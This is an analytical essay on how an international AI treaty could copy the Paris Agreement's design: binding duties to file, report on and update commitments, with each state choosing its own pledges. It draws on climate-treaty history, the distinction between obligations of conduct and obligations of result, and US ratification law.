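# Binding Procedures Around Self-Set National AI Commitments

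## What is binding and what each state chooses

A treaty can bind a state to a procedure and leave the substance to the state. The best-known case is the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty that governments adopted on 12 December 2015. Every state that has joined it must write and submit a climate plan, report on it, and replace it with a new one every five years. Each state decides what to promise in its plan.

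A Party is a state that has joined a treaty, though the European Union can be one too. A procedural duty requires a Party to submit, report on, explain or update a commitment, whatever the commitment says. A self-set commitment, or pledge, is one whose content the Party chooses itself. The hybrid design combines binding procedural duties with self-set commitments. Bodansky (2021), in *Paris Agreement*, an introductory note for a United Nations law library, uses "hybrid" more loosely, for a treaty in which only some provisions are legally binding. The narrower sense used here identifies the part that another treaty could copy.

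States have signed declarations on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), but no treaty requires them to have a policy for managing the severe risks of these models.

A treaty that did so on the Paris pattern might contain this model clause:

> Each Party shall prepare, communicate and maintain a national frontier-risk policy.

Under this hypothetical clause, a national frontier-risk policy would be a state's own plan for managing severe risks from frontier AI. The clause doesn't specify what the plan must contain, so one government might promise to license every large training run while another might promise to meet its developers once a year.

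### Legal form and legal character

Whether such a clause would be "binding" involves two questions. One is about legal form, which is whether the document as a whole is a treaty or something else, such as a political declaration. The other is about legal character, which is whether a particular provision puts a duty on the states that have joined. A treaty can contain many provisions that impose no duty.

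The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. The Paris Agreement easily meets this definition, as the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky explains in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (2016). The agreement's closing articles deal with ratification, withdrawal and entry into force, and such clauses make sense only in a treaty.

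A norm binds states if they create it through a recognised law-making process, whether or not a court can apply it or anybody can punish a breach. Bodansky made this point in reply to two prominent international lawyers who, he said, had applied the wrong tests to the Paris Agreement. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former president of the American Society of International Law, had called it "essentially a statement of good intentions" because it lacked enforceable rules, sanctions and a requirement that parliaments ratify it. Richard Falk had called it voluntary. Many international agreements, perhaps most, have little enforcement and no route to a court. Whether a rule is binding is also separate from how precise it is, since a binding rule can be very vague and a political promise quite exact.

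Bodansky admits that it is hard to explain, without circularity, what bindingness adds once courts, sanctions and precision are set aside. He relies on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's view that a rule is law when the officials who apply it regard compliance as required, not optional. This is a rather weak basis, and Bodansky does not claim to know how much bindingness affects what states do. In his reading, empirical studies had not settled the question by 2016.

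### "Shall", "should" and "will"

Drafters signal the legal character of a provision mostly through its verb. In a treaty, "shall" generally creates a legal obligation, "should" makes a recommendation, "encourage" makes a weaker one, and "may" gives permission. Article 4 of the Paris Agreement uses all four. Each Party "shall" communicate a climate plan every five years. Developed countries "should" keep taking the lead with emission targets that cover their whole economies, and developing countries are "encouraged" to move towards such targets over time. The least developed countries and small island states "may" prepare strategies suited to their circumstances. The last issue negotiators resolved at Paris was a "shall" that had got into the text where they had meant "should".

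The verb "will" is difficult to classify. Under Article 4.3 of the Paris Agreement, each new climate plan "will represent a progression" beyond the one before. Bodansky listed "will" among the verbs Parties use to state goals and expectations, and in his 2021 note he still classed Article 4.3 as an expectation. But in a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that "will" is prescriptive in this provision, even though the treaty does not define exactly what counts as a progression. Drafters can therefore no longer rely on "will" to express only a hope. "Recognize" looks safer. In Article 7, the Parties recognize that the need to adapt to climate change is significant, and the Court held that this gives context to other provisions but creates no duty of its own.

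The subject of the sentence also affects who is bound. "Each Party shall" clearly obliges every member individually. "Parties shall" may describe a duty they hold only as a group, though the Paris text is not consistent about this. Some provisions name nobody. Under Article 4.5, support "shall be provided" to developing countries, which Bodansky reads as an obligation on the regime in general rather than on any particular Party. A qualifier can also greatly weaken a "shall", as in the requirement that each Party engage in adaptation planning "as appropriate".

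All of this holds only inside a treaty. "Shall" in a political text creates no legal obligation, however firm it sounds.

Small changes in wording would therefore change what the model clause requires. In a treaty, the clause as written obliges each member separately, so a state that filed no frontier-risk policy would be in breach. If "should" replaced "shall", that state would not be in breach. If the clause read "National frontier-risk policies shall be prepared", it would be unclear who had to prepare them.

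### The Paris Agreement in outline

The Paris Agreement is the third treaty in a series, after the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992, which set up the institutions and the general objective, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Each Party to the Agreement submits a climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). Four articles of the Agreement set out most of the hybrid design.

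| Article | Subject | What binds | What does not bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | NDCs | Each Party must prepare, submit and maintain an NDC, renew it every five years, account for it, and pursue domestic measures aimed at its objectives | Achieving the NDC; adopting any particular type of target |
| 13 | Reporting and review | Each Party must regularly report its emissions and its progress on its NDC, and take part in expert and peer review | Reporting on climate impacts and adaptation ("should"); the review carries no penalties |
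| 14 | Collective stocktake | The Parties' conference must take stock every five years, starting in 2023, and the outcome must inform later national action | Any verdict on a single Party, since the stocktake covers collective progress only |
| 15 | Compliance committee | The treaty sets up an expert committee, which must report to the Parties' conference every year | Sanctions: the committee is facilitative and non-punitive |

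The articles work as a cycle. A Party submits an NDC and then reports on it, normally every two years. Experts check the report and other Parties discuss it. Every five years the Parties together compare their progress with the treaty's temperature goals, and each takes the result into account when writing its next NDC. Bodansky explains that the Agreement relies on transparency to hold Parties to account because it does not compel them to hit their targets. The idea is that publicly missing a target will damage a government's standing abroad and at home.

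Readings of the Article 4 duty to pursue domestic measures have changed. In 2016 Bodansky doubted that it bound Parties individually to carry out their NDCs. The provision refers to "Parties", whereas the preceding sentence of the Article refers to "Each Party", and it obliges them only to "pursue" measures with the aim of achieving their NDCs. The Court has since read it as binding every Party individually, but only to make best efforts, not to guarantee success. Bodansky and the Court agree that a Party does not break the Agreement merely by missing its own target. The Court also held that a Party's freedom to choose its target has limits, which Article 4.2 does not state.

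The procedural duties can also grow without a new treaty. Decisions of the Parties' conference do not ordinarily bind anyone, but they can have legal force where the Agreement requires Parties to act "in accordance with" such decisions or guidance. Several provisions do this, including those on the information that must accompany an NDC and on accounting for it. From 2018 on, the Parties used this power to write the Paris Rulebook, the Agreement's detailed implementing rules. The model clause for AI has no such phrase. If a treaty contained only that clause, its members would have no obvious way to require, say, a common format for frontier-risk policies without amending the treaty.

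### Kyoto and Copenhagen

Paris came after two very different attempts. Under the UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), governments negotiated emissions targets and put them in the treaty. Annex B lists a percentage for each developed country and for states then moving to a market economy, while developing countries had no targets. The figure is 92 for most of Western Europe, 93 for the United States, 94 for Japan, 100 for Russia and 108 for Australia. A country's legal limit for 2008–2012 was that percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990, multiplied by five for the five years of the period. A country with base-year emissions of 100 million tonnes and a figure of 92 could therefore emit 460 million tonnes over the period, plus any allowance it bought from others. Article 3 obliges these Parties to "ensure" that they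 stay within the limit, so exceeding it is itself a breach.

Even under the Kyoto Protocol, no government had to accept a target against its will, because an amendment to Annex B needs the written consent of the Party concerned. But Kyoto targets are part of the treaty, and changing one takes a formal amendment that other Parties must also adopt. An NDC is recorded in a public registry outside the Paris Agreement, and the Party that submitted it can strengthen it at any time without other Parties' approval.

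The Kyoto approach limited the share of world emissions that targets covered. The United States stayed out, and Bodansky estimates that countries with targets produced about a quarter of world emissions when the Protocol came into force in 2005. A second round of targets ran from 2013 to 2020, and there has been none since. The Protocol is still in force, however, and in the Court's view a state that missed its target in either round may have committed an internationally wrongful act.

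At the Copenhagen conference of December 2009, about twenty-five leaders and heads of delegation drafted the UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009), a short text with two almost empty tables at the back. Developed countries were to fill in the first by 31 January 2010 with their emission cuts by 2020 and the base years for those cuts. The second was for developing countries' actions. Bodansky (2010) points out in *The Copenhagen Climate Change Accord* that each developed country could define its own target, base year and accounting rules.

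The Accord never became law. Sudan, Venezuela, Bolivia, Nicaragua and a few others objected that a small group had bypassed the formal meetings, and the conference agreed only to "take note" of the text. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009) describes the Accord as an unofficial document attached to that decision. Inside Climate News' *Nearly 100 Countries Formally ‘Associate’ with Copenhagen Accord* reports that the convention's secretariat also held that the conference had "neither adopted nor endorsed" the text. So the Accord says that developed countries "shall provide" money and technology for adaptation and that they "commit to implement" their targets, but these commitments are only political.

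By 10 February 2010, more than ninety countries, which together produced over 80 per cent of global emissions, had written to the secretariat about the Copenhagen Accord. Some had written only to associate themselves with the Accord, and others only to list their plans. China, India and Brazil, none of which had a Kyoto target, were among those that submitted plans. Together, the pledges were not enough to meet the Accord's goal of keeping warming below 2°C.

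The Paris Agreement is a treaty, like Kyoto, but its members write their own targets, as they did at Copenhagen. Negotiators settled on this split largely to keep in states that would have refused binding targets. Bodansky calls the result a "Goldilocks" solution. Some Copenhagen pledges were so vague that nobody could tell what the country had promised, so Paris requires each Party to supply the information needed to make its NDC clear. More than 180 states submitted intended contributions before the Paris conference opened, far more than had targets under Kyoto. But the first round of NDCs, like the Copenhagen pledges, fell short of the temperature goal, and the treaty depends on later rounds to close the gap.

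An AI treaty could follow any of the same three patterns. Under the Kyoto pattern, governments would negotiate a limit, perhaps on the size of training runs, write it into an annex, and treat any excess as a breach. Under the Copenhagen pattern, leaders would issue a statement with a blank table for each government to fill in its own row, and a government that left its row empty would face embarrassment at most. Under the model clause, a government that left its row empty would be breaking the law, while one that wrote "we will continue to monitor developments" could at least argue that it had complied.

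## Obligations of conduct and obligations of result

Parties can miss their own targets without breaking the Paris Agreement because some treaty duties require an outcome and others require only an effort.

### Result and conduct

An obligation of result requires a specified outcome, and a state breaks it if that outcome does not occur. An obligation of conduct requires adequate efforts towards an outcome, so a state can miss the outcome without breaking the obligation. In *Obligations of conduct in the international law on climate change*, the legal scholar Benoit Mayer (2018) explains that it would be unreasonable to hold a doctor liable for every patient she fails to cure. But she must treat each patient as well as she can, and she may face professional, civil or even criminal liability if she does not.

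The distinction comes from French private law, and international courts later adopted it. The Kyoto targets are obligations of result, so a country that exceeded its limit could not defend itself by showing how hard it had tried. A country whose emissions fell only because a recession had closed its factories would have complied without trying. Shmakova (2026), in *States' Obligations in Relation to Nationally Determined Contributions under the Paris Agreement*, a paper from a Moscow research centre, points out that a state can breach an obligation of conduct even when the hoped-for outcome occurs, if its own efforts were too weak.

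Treaty drafters tend to choose obligations of conduct when no government could guarantee the outcome, or when the outcome depends on private actors. Human rights law, for example, requires a state to protect people from private violence, but a state can't promise to prevent all of it. Mayer adds that nobody can predict the cost of meeting a specific emissions target over a decade or more. In his view, obligations of conduct encourage states to join climate treaties and to promise more when they do. The same reasons apply fairly well to frontier AI, where private companies train most of the models and no government knows what those models will be able to do in five years.

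Due diligence is the standard of care by which lawyers judge a state's efforts under an obligation of conduct. It generally requires the state to adopt suitable rules and enforce them with some vigilance, including against private companies. In 2011, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that measures that are diligent enough at one time may no longer be so as scientific knowledge advances, and that riskier activities may require greater diligence.

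### Procedure and substance

Duties can also be separated by what they are about. Procedural duties concern only the handling of a commitment, while substantive duties deal with the problem itself, such as emissions or dangerous AI models. This distinction is easy to confuse with the one between result and conduct because the main procedural duties in the Paris Agreement are obligations of result, and its central substantive duty on emissions is an obligation of conduct. Treaties can also combine these types of duty in other ways.

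| | Obligation of result | Obligation of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **Procedural** | Submit an NDC every five years (Paris, Article 4.9) | Strive to write a long-term emissions strategy (Paris, Article 4.19, if its "should" were a "shall") |
| **Substantive** | Keep emissions within a fixed limit (Kyoto, Article 3) | Pursue domestic measures aimed at the NDC's objectives (Paris, Article 4.2) |

Almost any government can write a document and send it to a secretariat, so drafters can make filing an obligation of result and seldom need a procedural obligation of conduct. The Paris Agreement is therefore strictest about filing documents and more lenient about emissions.

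### Article 4.2, sentence by sentence

The first of Article 4.2's two sentences provides that every Party to the Agreement "shall prepare, communicate and maintain successive nationally determined contributions that it intends to achieve". Rajamani reports in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations* that the Court classified this filing duty as procedural and as an obligation of result. "Prepare" and "communicate" require a Party to produce a document and submit it. "Maintain" presumably also bars a Party from withdrawing its NDC without replacing it, and "successive" makes the duty recur.

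The words "that it intends to achieve" are harder to classify. They don't require the Party to achieve its NDC, but they do suggest that a government should not file a target it already plans to abandon. Showing that a government had done so would require evidence of its private plans on the day it filed.

The closing sentence contains the effort duty, under which Parties "shall pursue domestic mitigation measures, with the aim of achieving the objectives" of their NDCs. (Mitigation means cutting emissions or removing greenhouse gases from the air.) This duty is substantive because it concerns what governments do about emissions, and it is an obligation of conduct. One late draft of the Agreement used "implement", which Bodansky also regards as an obligation of conduct, while a duty to "achieve" would have been an obligation of result like the Kyoto targets. The negotiators instead adopted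 a duty to "pursue" measures, so no Party has to achieve its target.

Whether the effort duty had any legal force was disputed for several years. Besides the points about "Parties" and "pursue", Bodansky gave two arguments that it had none. First, the 1992 climate convention used similar language about an "aim", and most lawyers thought that this created no obligation. Second, Article 4.2 refers to the "objectives" of an NDC ("whatever that might mean", in his words) rather than its specific content. He read the words before the sentence's comma as repeating a duty that states already had under the convention, and the words after it as only linking that duty to NDCs.

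Mayer argued that the effort duty is binding. He called it arguably the Agreement's "centre of gravity", because it brings the content of NDCs into the treaty's system of obligations. Without it, states would have to write plans but have no duty under the Agreement to act on them. Mayer also distinguished the 1992 precedent, where the convention merely affirmed a goal, from the Paris text, under which Parties "shall pursue" measures with the goal in view. Not much can depend on the comma, because it does not appear in the French and Arabic versions of the Agreement, and all six language versions have equal authority.

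Mayer's reading seems better, and the Court agreed with it on this point in its 2025 opinion. If the effort duty only repeated the convention, the negotiators would have had little reason to mention NDCs in it.

### Can an NDC bind by itself?

Mayer has also argued that, independently of Article 4.2, an NDC can bind the state that submits it. The argument relies on a rule about unilateral declarations, public statements by which one state takes on a legal obligation without an agreement with another state.

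In the leading case, decided in 1974, Australia and New Zealand had sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the case was pending, the French president and his ministers said publicly that France would stop these tests. The Court held that the statements bound France, although no treaty required them and France had received nothing in return. It reasoned that states may rely on such a declaration and that good faith requires the declaring state to keep it. But the state must have intended to bind itself. In a 1986 border case between Burkina Faso and Mali, the Court found no such intention in a public statement by Mali's head of state.

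An NDC is a public, written document that a government submits to an international body for other governments to read. If the government also intended it to be binding, the state would be bound both by Article 4.2, to make efforts, and by its own declaration, to do whatever the NDC promised. The second obligation could be one of result and could cover matters other than emissions. Much depends on the wording. The European Union's 2015 submission described the EU as "committed to a binding target", while the United States wrote that it "intends to achieve" its target. On Mayer's argument, the EU may have bound itself to a result, and the United States probably did not.

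Petra Minnerop, a professor of international law at Durham, goes further in *Nationally Determined Contributions Post-Global Stocktake* (2025). She argues that states expressed the intention to be bound when they joined the Paris Agreement. She separates the form of a legal act from its content. By joining, a state accepted a duty to submit a particular kind of legal instrument but kept the freedom to choose its content. She calls NDCs "prescribed qualified unilateral acts". They are prescribed because the treaty requires them, and qualified because the treaty's rules and five-yearly stocktakes gradually narrow the choice of content.

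She compares NDCs with similar acts under other treaties. Each member of the Ramsar Convention on wetlands must designate at least one wetland for protection and may choose which. The designation has legal effects, and the presence of such sites helped trigger Costa Rica's duty to assess the environmental impact of a road near its border with Nicaragua. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, each government writes its own binding schedule of the markets it will open. These examples show that a state can bind itself through a document whose content it chose, but they don't establish that NDCs work this way. The trade schedules become part of the services agreement itself, whereas NDCs stay in a registry outside the Paris Agreement.

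Minnerop also surveyed the 195 NDCs in the public registry and found none in which a state withdrew its intention to be bound. She concedes that a binding instrument may contain no clear obligation, in which case it lacks "teeth". Japan, for example, avoided wording that would commit it to a result, and Russia made its target subject to "sustainable and balanced" social and economic development.

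Her theory faces several objections. The negotiators chose the word "contribution" over "commitment" and avoided any duty to achieve NDCs. If each NDC were binding anyway, submitting one would impose on states an obligation that they had refused to put in the treaty. Minnerop replies that the 2013 decision that introduced the word "contributions" expressly left their legal nature open. She adds that binding accounting rules would make little sense if the NDCs they apply to were merely political statements.

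Her reply about accounting is not very convincing, because a regulator can oblige a company to publish an honest profit forecast without obliging it to make that profit. The survey is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it treats silence as continuing consent. Under the principles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2006, a unilateral declaration creates obligations only if its terms are clear and specific, and interpreters must resolve doubts about its scope narrowly. Mayer's version withstands these objections better because it depends on each state's own words, but it probably binds only the few states that chose firm wording. Shmakova similarly holds that targets are not international obligations unless the state has explicitly given them that status.

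### Four states under the model clause

The model clause for AI copies only the filing duty from Article 4.2. A treaty on the full Paris pattern would also need an effort duty, such as:

> Each Party shall pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving the objectives of its policy.

Four invented states, all members of a treaty containing both sentences, show what each duty covers.

A state that files nothing breaks the filing duty. Anyone can prove the breach by checking the registry after the deadline, and the state can't excuse it by saying that its officials worked hard on a draft. In 2023 the Paris Agreement's compliance committee found in much this way that the Holy See had no NDC on file, and the Holy See then submitted one. But a state that files nothing probably doesn't break the effort duty, since it has no policy with objectives to pursue.

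Suppose a state files a policy that reads, in full, "The government will address risks from AI as appropriate." On a plain reading, the state has complied with the filing duty, and the effort duty adds almost nothing because the line contains no objective that anyone could test. Any dispute would be about law, since the text is there for anyone to read. A critic might say that one empty sentence is not a "policy", so the state has in effect filed nothing. The Court took a similar view of the Paris Agreement when it found that merely formal submission does not satisfy Article 4. Rajamani, who acted as counsel for Vanuatu in that case, considers it "a bit more of a stretch" to read requirements about content into a procedural duty. In her account, the Paris institutions can hold a Party to account for a missing NDC but not for what an NDC contains.

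A hypothetical state pledges to test every model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power before its developer releases it. In the first year, developers finish ten such models. The government passes a law giving its testers access, hires staff and asks for all ten. One developer refuses, and the government takes it to court. Two other models arrive in the same week, when the testers are already fully occupied. The state tests only seven of the ten models and misses its target, but it has very likely complied with both duties. To show this, it would need to produce the law, its budget, its letters to developers and the court papers. A critic could still argue that a diligent government would have hired more testers.

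If the pledge had been a target in an annex, as under Kyoto, the three missing tests would have been enough to prove a breach. They might also have been enough if the state had declared in its policy that it was legally bound to test every model. The theory of unilateral declarations matters most in that case. If the state had written only that it "intends" to test them all, the theory would probably make no difference.

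**A state that makes the same pledge and does nothing** has met the filing duty, because it filed a good policy on time, but it has broken the effort duty. It has broken that duty because it did nothing, not because ten models went untested. Complete inactivity is the easiest failure of effort to prove, since there is no law, no budget, no testing staff and no request to any developer. A real government would rarely do nothing at all. It might set up a working group that meets twice, and a critic would then have to show that two meetings were not an adequate effort.

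Without the added sentence, this last state would have broken no obligation under the model clause, and only the first of the four would be in clear breach.

The comparison also reveals a perverse incentive to make empty pledges. The state that tested seven models did far more for safety than the state that filed one empty line, yet it is the one that might have to defend its efforts, because its specific pledge gave critics something to measure. A cautious legal adviser might therefore recommend against making a specific pledge.

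### Why effort is harder to prove than filing

A public registry can show whether a state has filed, but judging whether it has tried hard enough requires facts, a standard and somebody with the authority to apply that standard.

The government holds most of the facts. Outsiders can usually find a law or a published budget, but they may not learn how often inspectors visited a company or why a ministry dropped a proposal. For AI, commercial secrecy and national security would probably keep even more hidden, including test results.

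The outcome is not a reliable substitute for these facts. The state in the example tested seven models because three others were out of its reach, while another state might test all its models because only one developer happened to cross the threshold. A very large shortfall is still some evidence of weak effort and may justify asking the government for an explanation.

People can also disagree about whether a state has met the standard even when they agree on the facts. Shmakova notes that assessors must consider whether a state's actions were efficient, proportionate and adequate. She lists elements of due diligence that the Court has identified, including risk assessment, use of the best available science, cooperation with other states, and working systems of regulation and monitoring. The standard also depends on each state's capabilities. A small country with no AI developers would not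 need as many testers as the United States, but it's not obvious how many either would need.

Finally, someone has to decide whether a Party has made enough effort, and almost nobody within the Paris system can. Expert reviewers of national reports may not judge whether an NDC or a Party's domestic actions are adequate, and the compliance committee may not address the content of NDCs. If anyone judges a Party's effort, it is therefore a court.

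A treaty can make effort easier to prove by requiring records of it. An AI treaty could oblige each Party to publish an annual list of the models above its threshold, state which ones it tested, and give a reason for each one it did not. Publishing the list would be a procedural obligation of result, so failure to publish would itself be a breach. A state that tested seven of its ten models would already have most of its defence on file. A state that tested none would have to list all ten as untested and give a reason for each, or commit a breach that anyone could verify. The Paris reporting duty is a milder version of this method. The method works less well against a government that is willing to invent reasons, because readers could not easily tell whether a developer had really refused testing or the government was making an excuse.

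## How the split was negotiated at Paris in 2015

The Paris Agreement obliges each Party to file a climate plan but not to achieve it, because some governments wanted binding targets and others refused them. The United States had an unusual reason to refuse, since under American law the treaty's content affected whether the president could join without the Senate's consent.

### The Senate and Kyoto

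At a conference in Berlin in 1995, the members of the UNFCCC agreed to negotiate stronger emissions commitments for developed countries and to exempt developing countries from any new ones. The US Senate objected on 25 July 1997, less than five months before those negotiations produced the Kyoto Protocol, by voting 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican.

The U.S. Senate's 1997 Byrd-Hagel resolution (*S. Res. 98*) opposed signing any climate agreement that set new limits for developed countries without also setting "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period, or any that would seriously harm the American economy. The senators expected developing countries' emissions to overtake those of the United States and other industrialised countries as early as 2015, and feared job losses and trade disadvantages.

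The resolution expressed only the "sense of the Senate", so President Bill Clinton was free to ignore it, and he signed Kyoto in 1998. But a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and the Senate had passed the resolution unanimously, so a protocol that gave China and India no targets had little chance. Clinton never sent it to the Senate. In 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States did not intend to join.

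### An ambiguous mandate

The next attempt at a treaty began in December 2011 in Durban, South Africa. The European Union, small island states and many others wanted a mandate to negotiate a new legal agreement. India insisted on keeping open a weaker option, a decision by the UNFCCC's annual conference. The talks ran more than 36 hours over time before governments agreed to develop a protocol, another legal instrument or "an agreed outcome with legal force".

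The phrase "legal force" in the negotiating mandate had no accepted meaning. The EU could read it as a promise of a treaty, while India could argue that a conference decision would be enough if it recorded actions that were binding under each country's own law. Bodansky, who attended the Paris conference as an adviser to a climate policy centre, thinks the phrase worked as a compromise because neither side had to give up its position. The dispute then faded, and by early 2015 most negotiators assumed they were writing a treaty. Legal experts who met informally at Mont Pelerin in Switzerland that February largely agreed that only a treaty would satisfy the mandate.

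The Durban mandate also required the new agreement to apply to all Parties, and it did not mention the lists that had separated developed from developing countries since 1992. This removed the feature of Kyoto that the senators had attacked most directly, but it did not settle whether any Party's target would be binding.

### New Zealand's proposal

In March 2014 New Zealand proposed that countries write their commitments in national schedules "supplementary to, and outside of" the binding agreement, according to a summary by IISD (2014), a research institute that follows the talks. Common rules would cover how countries submitted these commitments, measured and reported their emissions, and raised their ambition over time.

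Todd Stern, the chief American climate negotiator, praised the idea in a speech at Yale that October. According to the NZ Herald, he said states would be legally bound to submit a schedule and to follow rules on accounting, reporting, review and updating, but the schedule's content would not bind them internationally. The Paris Agreement treats NDCs in a very similar way.

A group of Latin American countries proposed that each state choose its own contribution, which would then be legally binding. The least developed countries wanted a review of whether the contributions were adequate. Rajamani, who worked on the UN secretariat's drafting team at the conference, writes in *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement* that the EU and small island states argued for requiring Parties to implement or achieve their contributions. The United States, China and India strenuously opposed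 this.

Governments also had a smaller dispute about where to keep the contributions. The United States, Canada and New Zealand wanted them outside the treaty so that governments could update them quickly. Some other governments worried that this would make it easy to revise them downwards.

The United States had reasons beyond the Senate for opposing binding targets. In *Testimony of Special Envoy for Climate Change Todd D. Stern*, given to a Senate subcommittee in October 2015, Stern (2015) argued that many countries would refuse such targets and that others would "low-ball" them for fear of the consequences of missing them. The EU's side reasonably answered that governments take legal duties more seriously and suffer more damage to their reputation when they break them. Nobody could settle the argument with evidence, because that would require comparing agreements that differed only in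 their legal force.

France and the United States sometimes meant different things by "treaty". In November 2015, after US Secretary of State John Kerry played down the idea of a binding treaty, French President François Hollande replied that there would be no agreement unless it was legally binding (Fortune, 2015). His foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, suggested that Kerry was "confused". In American usage, a "treaty" is usually an agreement that goes to the Senate, a narrower meaning than in international law. France could therefore have a treaty in the international sense without the United States accepting a binding target.

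### What a president could accept alone

American law recognises several ways to join an international agreement. The president can seek the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an ordinary majority in both houses of Congress. The president can also accept some agreements alone, relying on an existing law, an earlier treaty or the constitutional powers of the office. Agreements joined in any of these ways bind the United States equally in international law. By 2015 the country had joined about 95 per cent of its international agreements without a two-thirds Senate vote.

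President Barack Obama could not expect either house of Congress to approve a climate treaty. The Senate had even declined to approve a convention on the rights of disabled people that was modelled on American law. His ability to join the Paris agreement therefore depended heavily on what its text required. Seven months before the conference, Bodansky (2015) analysed which duties a president could probably accept alone in *Legal Options for U.S. Acceptance of a New Climate Change Agreement*.

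| Possible duty | Could the president accept it alone? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve the national target | Doubtful | No US law capped national emissions, and in 1992 the government had told senators that it expected to send them any protocol with targets |
| Implement the target through domestic law | Doubtful | The US target, a cut of 26–28 per cent from 2005 levels by 2025, was not in US law either |
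| Provide new funding | Doubtful | Congress controls spending |
| Submit, update and report on a plan, and accept review | Probably | Presidents may communicate with foreign governments, and the UNFCCC already required similar reports |

The EU proposed a duty to "implement" NDCs as a milder alternative to a duty to "achieve" them. The compromise failed because either duty would have committed the United States to an emissions target that Congress had never approved. The EU and the United States could still agree on strong duties to submit and report.

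The United States can sometimes accept a binding duty without a vote in Congress. Obama had recently accepted the Minamata Convention on mercury this way, despite its quite detailed rules, because existing American law was enough to carry them out. Some lawyers thought he could go further on climate. Wirth (2015) argued that, depending on their form, even binding emissions commitments might not need the Senate or new legislation, because parts of Obama's domestic climate programme could supply the authority.

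Bodansky was more cautious. Courts have rarely ruled on the limits of the president's power, and the Supreme Court cases mostly concern the recognition of foreign governments and the settlement of claims. It was also unclear whether anyone would have standing to sue. A president willing to take the risk might have accepted a binding target, but the Obama administration did not try. In October 2015 the State Department told the chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that it was not seeking an agreement with legally binding emissions targets.

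### One word on the last day

On Saturday 12 December 2015, the French hosts presented what they called the final draft. Under its Article 4.4, developed countries "shall continue taking the lead by undertaking economy-wide absolute emission reduction targets". An absolute target limits total emissions, not emissions per unit of output. Developing countries only "should" continue to enhance their efforts. Earlier drafts had used "should" for both groups.

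Kerry refused to accept the word "shall" in the text. *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord* (2015), a post on the American law blog Balkinization, quotes him recalling his reaction: "We cannot do this and we will not do this." The American delegates apparently thought that using the word would require approval from the Senate or Congress. The French reportedly warned that reopening the text could bring down the whole deal, since India and others also wanted changes.

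It is less clear that "shall" would have had this effect. In his May report, Bodansky had suggested that a treaty could require each NDC to include an emissions target and still be procedural, as long as no party had to implement or achieve the target. If "undertaking" a target meant only adopting one, the United States had already done so. But the word could also mean taking on the cuts themselves, and a hostile Senate would surely have preferred that reading, so the administration had little reason to risk accepting "shall".

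Developing countries saw the change from "shall" to "should" differently. For *Paris Agreement adopted after last minute 'technical corrections'*, Raman and Chiew interviewed Gurdial Singh Nijar, spokesperson for the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a negotiating group. He said the French had read out the "shall" version to his group that morning, and the group had accepted it because it preserved a distinction between developed and developing countries. He called this distinction a "super-red line". When EU negotiators asked the group to accept "should", it answered that the United States ought to raise the matter openly in the hall.

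The meeting was due to resume at 3.45 in the afternoon but began at about 7.15. A UN official read out the new wording among a list of "technical corrections", and Fabius soon brought down the gavel. Nicaragua's delegate had raised his flag to speak, but Fabius did not call on him until after the adoption.

Officials have never agreed on how "shall" got into the draft. Climate Home News quotes a British official who called it a typo and an American who called it a "technical error". Days later Stern was still baffled, according to The Hill's *Negotiator*. Nijar could not believe that anyone would call it a mistake. Jepsen, Lundgren and colleagues, in *Negotiating the Paris Agreement*, find it unsurprising that exhausted delegates from many countries remember the episode differently. The earlier drafts make a simple error plausible, but the group that had accepted the wording that morning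 still lost something it believed it had won.

### Membership gained and lost

The bargain led countries to join quickly. To enter into force, the Agreement needed at least 55 Parties producing 55 per cent of global emissions, and it did so on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months after its adoption. Obama had accepted it in September without asking the Senate. In his 2021 note, Bodansky credited its hybrid approach with "virtually universal acceptance". Nobody can test this by rerunning the negotiation with binding targets, but Kyoto's limited coverage and the firm refusal of the United States, China and India to accept such targets make his explanation convincing.

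The bargain did not keep the United States in the Paris Agreement. President Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the country would leave. A Party cannot give notice of withdrawal in its first three years, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice, so the United States remained a Party until 4 November 2020. President Joe Biden brought it back on 19 February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. The second exit was faster because the three-year period had already passed.

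Senate approval probably would not have legally prevented the US withdrawal. Bodansky (2016), in *Could a Future President Reverse U.S. Approval of the Paris Agreement?*, explains that a president can in practice end American participation whichever route the country used to join. He notes that President Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan on his own authority, although the Senate had approved it. Senators sued, but the Supreme Court did not rule on whether Carter had the power to do so. Senate approval might still have made withdrawal politically harder by showing broader support. But Obama could not get that approval, so the realistic alternative was a treaty without the United States. The country joined without Senate approval and was outside the Agreement for only 107 days of its first nine years.

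The exit clause was part of the legal case for joining. In Bodansky's analysis, a president has a stronger claim to accept an agreement alone if a successor can leave it. Making it easier to join by allowing exit is awkward for any treaty that depends on one government's continued participation.

### What would recur in an AI negotiation

The two-thirds rule and the ways of avoiding it would also apply to an AI treaty. The model clause contains only a filing duty, the kind that a president has the best case for accepting without Senate consent. Before Paris, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, published a similar view about climate, arguing that a binding duty merely to announce a target would not be onerous enough to require that consent.

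But the legal case would be weaker for AI than for climate. Obama could rely on a Senate-approved treaty, the UNFCCC, which already required national programmes and reports. The Senate has approved no such treaty on frontier AI. Obama could also cite the Clean Air Act and a 1987 law in which Congress had called for international cooperation on climate change. For AI, a president would need to find similar support in whatever Congress had passed by then, or rely mainly on the power to communicate with foreign governments.

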